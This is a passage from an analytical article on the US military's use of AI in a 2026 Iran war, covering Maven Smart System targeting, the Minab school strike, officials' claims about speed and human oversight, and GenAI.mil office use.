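Michael wants drones from different makers to fly together in swarms, and said this would multiply combat power by "10 to 100x". Inside Unmanned Systems reported no evidence for that range. The other panelists were more concerned with supply. Tara Murphy Dougherty, who runs the software company Govini, said that before the Iran war her firm had found that a small drone's wooden propeller depended on too few suppliers. The firm identified alternatives, and production held up when demand jumped. Peter Tague, the investor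 on the panel, warned that defense technology was in a hype cycle and that investors would leave if many companies failed.

In some cases Michael would take the human out of the decision to fire. His examples were minesweeping, shooting down missiles from space and using lasers against drone swarms. He called the debate over autonomous weapons "a little ideological". At Hudson he described a Chinese hypersonic missile that would hit an American city in 10 minutes, which might not give a person enough time to respond.

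These cases suit automation because the targets are weapons, and waiting can be more dangerous than a false alarm. But they are easy cases, and they don't help much in deciding whether software should choose a building to bomb, where the difficulty is knowing what the building is and who is inside. Michael accepted that some final decisions need human oversight, but his examples leave out most of the hard choices between the easy cases and those decisions.

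### Are target lists "independent of AI"?

When asked at Hudson about AI in targeting, Michael said that a very sophisticated group develops target lists "independently of AI". AI could then advise on when to strike, given the weather and the positions of US and allied forces. This would save resources and reduce the risk of hitting friendly troops.

Later a reporter asked how the department was protecting civilians, given how much AI the military was said to be using in Iran. Michael said he couldn't discuss how the military was using AI, but repeated that target lists came from elsewhere. He said the military was at a "very early" stage and used AI for "human drudgery", such as drafting orders and planning supply routes, rather than for human judgment.

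AI has a larger role in published accounts of Maven. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes how the military plans strikes. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a no-strike list of places such as schools. A specialist matches targets with weapons, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences. Planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff use the plan to write orders for individual units. Maven helps generate the targets, choose the weapons and assess the damage.

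*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes what users see. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around each possible target in satellite or drone video. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a target, compares the available means of attack by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the strike and watches the result, all in one program.

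In the Iran war, Maven suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates and an order of priority, according to a Washington Post report summarized in The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior officials also said the Pentagon had used Maven to identify top-priority targets. An unnamed Pentagon official said the department aims to help troops find and identify targets faster, according to AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026).

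Michael's statement may be true in a narrow sense, but "independently" is too strong a word for how the military appears to have worked in Iran. If he meant only language models, The New York Times (2026) partly supports him. It reported that Claude did not directly create targets but did work with Maven to identify points of interest. He may also have meant the final list, because Pentagon policy requires people to select every target, according to Defense One. But suppose software proposes 300 of 5,000 sites and officers approve 280 of those 300. The officers have chosen every target, but the software has heavily narrowed their choice.

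### Speed, and the school in Minab

US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times what had been possible before Maven, according to CSIS. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds. Staff had longer than that to review each target, because many people work at once and can prepare targets before a war begins.

In his testimony, Stanley said that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting "from days into seconds", and elsewhere that synchronizing targeting in the region had gone "from weeks to hours". These could be separate tasks, since software can retrieve a target's details in seconds while staff still need hours to agree on a schedule of strikes. Stanley did not explain how either reduction was measured.

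The best published comparison comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024. CSIS reports that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of an Iraq War cell with more than 2,000. This is impressive evidence of efficiency, but it doesn't show how accurate the targeting would be in a war.

On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the city of Minab. It killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Other accounts put the death toll as high as 175. US officials have told reporters that the United States was involved, but by late November the Pentagon had not released its investigation.

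*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images showed that walls and separate entrances now divided it from the base, and some analysts had noticed, but the main targeting database still listed it as a military site. Bloomberg's sources also blamed rushed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) cites three people who told CNN that the targeting platform displayed warnings to recheck old intelligence, but that officials ignored them for "expediency".

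People interviewed for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed humans. The stale database supports their view, because people had failed to correct it. However, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both accounts can be right, because software that draws on an old record can repeat a human mistake, and a faster process leaves people less time to catch it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI amplifies existing failures.

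AI might also have prevented the strike. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, some targeting experts hope for future tools that automatically check targets against public sources such as Google Maps and flag a school for human review. But Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, argues that there is no evidence Maven has made targeting more accurate or less harmful. Michael's claim in Tampa that AI lets troops be "more precise" needs such evidence, for example a comparison of civilian deaths per strike with and without the software.

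Speed has not won the war either. By July, Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that his target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking US forces in November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

### Adm. Bradley's caution

Adm. Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, was more cautious than Michael at the same conference. He said troops "have to be very careful" about how they bring AI into "the delivery of lethality", according to AP. He could imagine AI one day determining what to hit, but people would first need confidence that it would deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered".

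Bradley was open to combat AI, and in one respect he went further than Michael did in June, since he was willing to consider AI choosing targets. But Bradley wants confidence in the system before troops rely on it, whereas Michael said at Hudson that the right amount of risk depends on the enemy, and that the US would use AI "much differently" in a major conflict over Taiwan. Bradley's condition would be hardest to meet in such a war, because there would be little time for testing.

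Other leaders of Bradley's command talked mostly about using AI for paperwork. Its top enlisted official, Sgt. Maj. Andrew Krogman, said AI could handle administrative tasks and free up operators. Special operations units already use generative AI "heavily" to allocate resources and deploy forces but are only beginning to try it for tactical operations, according to Defense One's *Smaller, easier, smarter* (2026). Helen Toner of Georgetown University told AP that military AI is both an office assistant and a targeting tool.

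### Does office use prepare the military for combat AI?

Stanley came close to treating the office platform and battlefield AI as one project. After praising AI's performance in Iran, he told Congress that the question was no longer whether it works but how to scale it "to over three million users". That figure covers the department's whole workforce, including the majority who will never plan a strike.

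Some habits should still carry over from GenAI.mil to Maven. CSIS reports that Maven includes a tool for asking questions about uploaded documents and another for building assistants, and both seem similar to functions of GenAI.mil. A staff officer who has learned on GenAI.mil to supply the right files, ask narrow questions and check answers against the source would have a head start. Bad habits would carry over too, such as trusting a summary because it is fluent.

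Some office tasks are also part of fighting a war. Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, told Congress that during the Iran war his troops used AI "bots" to turn top secret intelligence into a version classified only as secret within seconds, so that drone operators could see it. The task resembles rewriting a memo for a wider audience, but a mistake could expose a spy if the bot leaves in too much detail, or the drone crew might miss a danger if it removes too much.

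The infrastructure carries over less well to the battlefield. GenAI.mil's security approval doesn't cover classified work, and Michael has said that connecting a model to classified systems takes far more effort than putting it on a public cloud. Special operators also need tools that work without a network connection, but most current tools run in large data centers. To address this, Stanley plans a portable "data center in a box" for use near the front.

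| | GenAI.mil | Maven Smart System |
|---|---|---|
| Main uses | drafting, summarizing, searching | finding targets, matching weapons, assessing damage |
| Network | nonclassified | classified |
| Data | users' files and web searches | satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals |
| Users in May 2026 | over 1.4 million had tried it | over 50,000 |
| Who approves the result | usually the user | a commander, with legal advice |
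| Example of a mistake | a wrong date in a memo | a strike on the wrong building |

Maven's 50,000 users are a better guide to the spread of combat AI than the 1.5 million people who had tried GenAI.mil, a group about 30 times as large. But the number of users doesn't measure whether they would notice a bad target. The Pentagon could test this by giving staff 1,000 old target files, including 20 for former military sites that are now schools or clinics, and recording how many of the 20 they catch when working at wartime speed.

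The Pentagon may struggle to run such tests widely. A Royal Australian Air Force study guide on AI in the Iran war cites experts who warn that the Pentagon lacks the workforce, testing facilities and evaluation methods to verify these systems independently. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". He said militaries rarely ask for AI features that would prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them".
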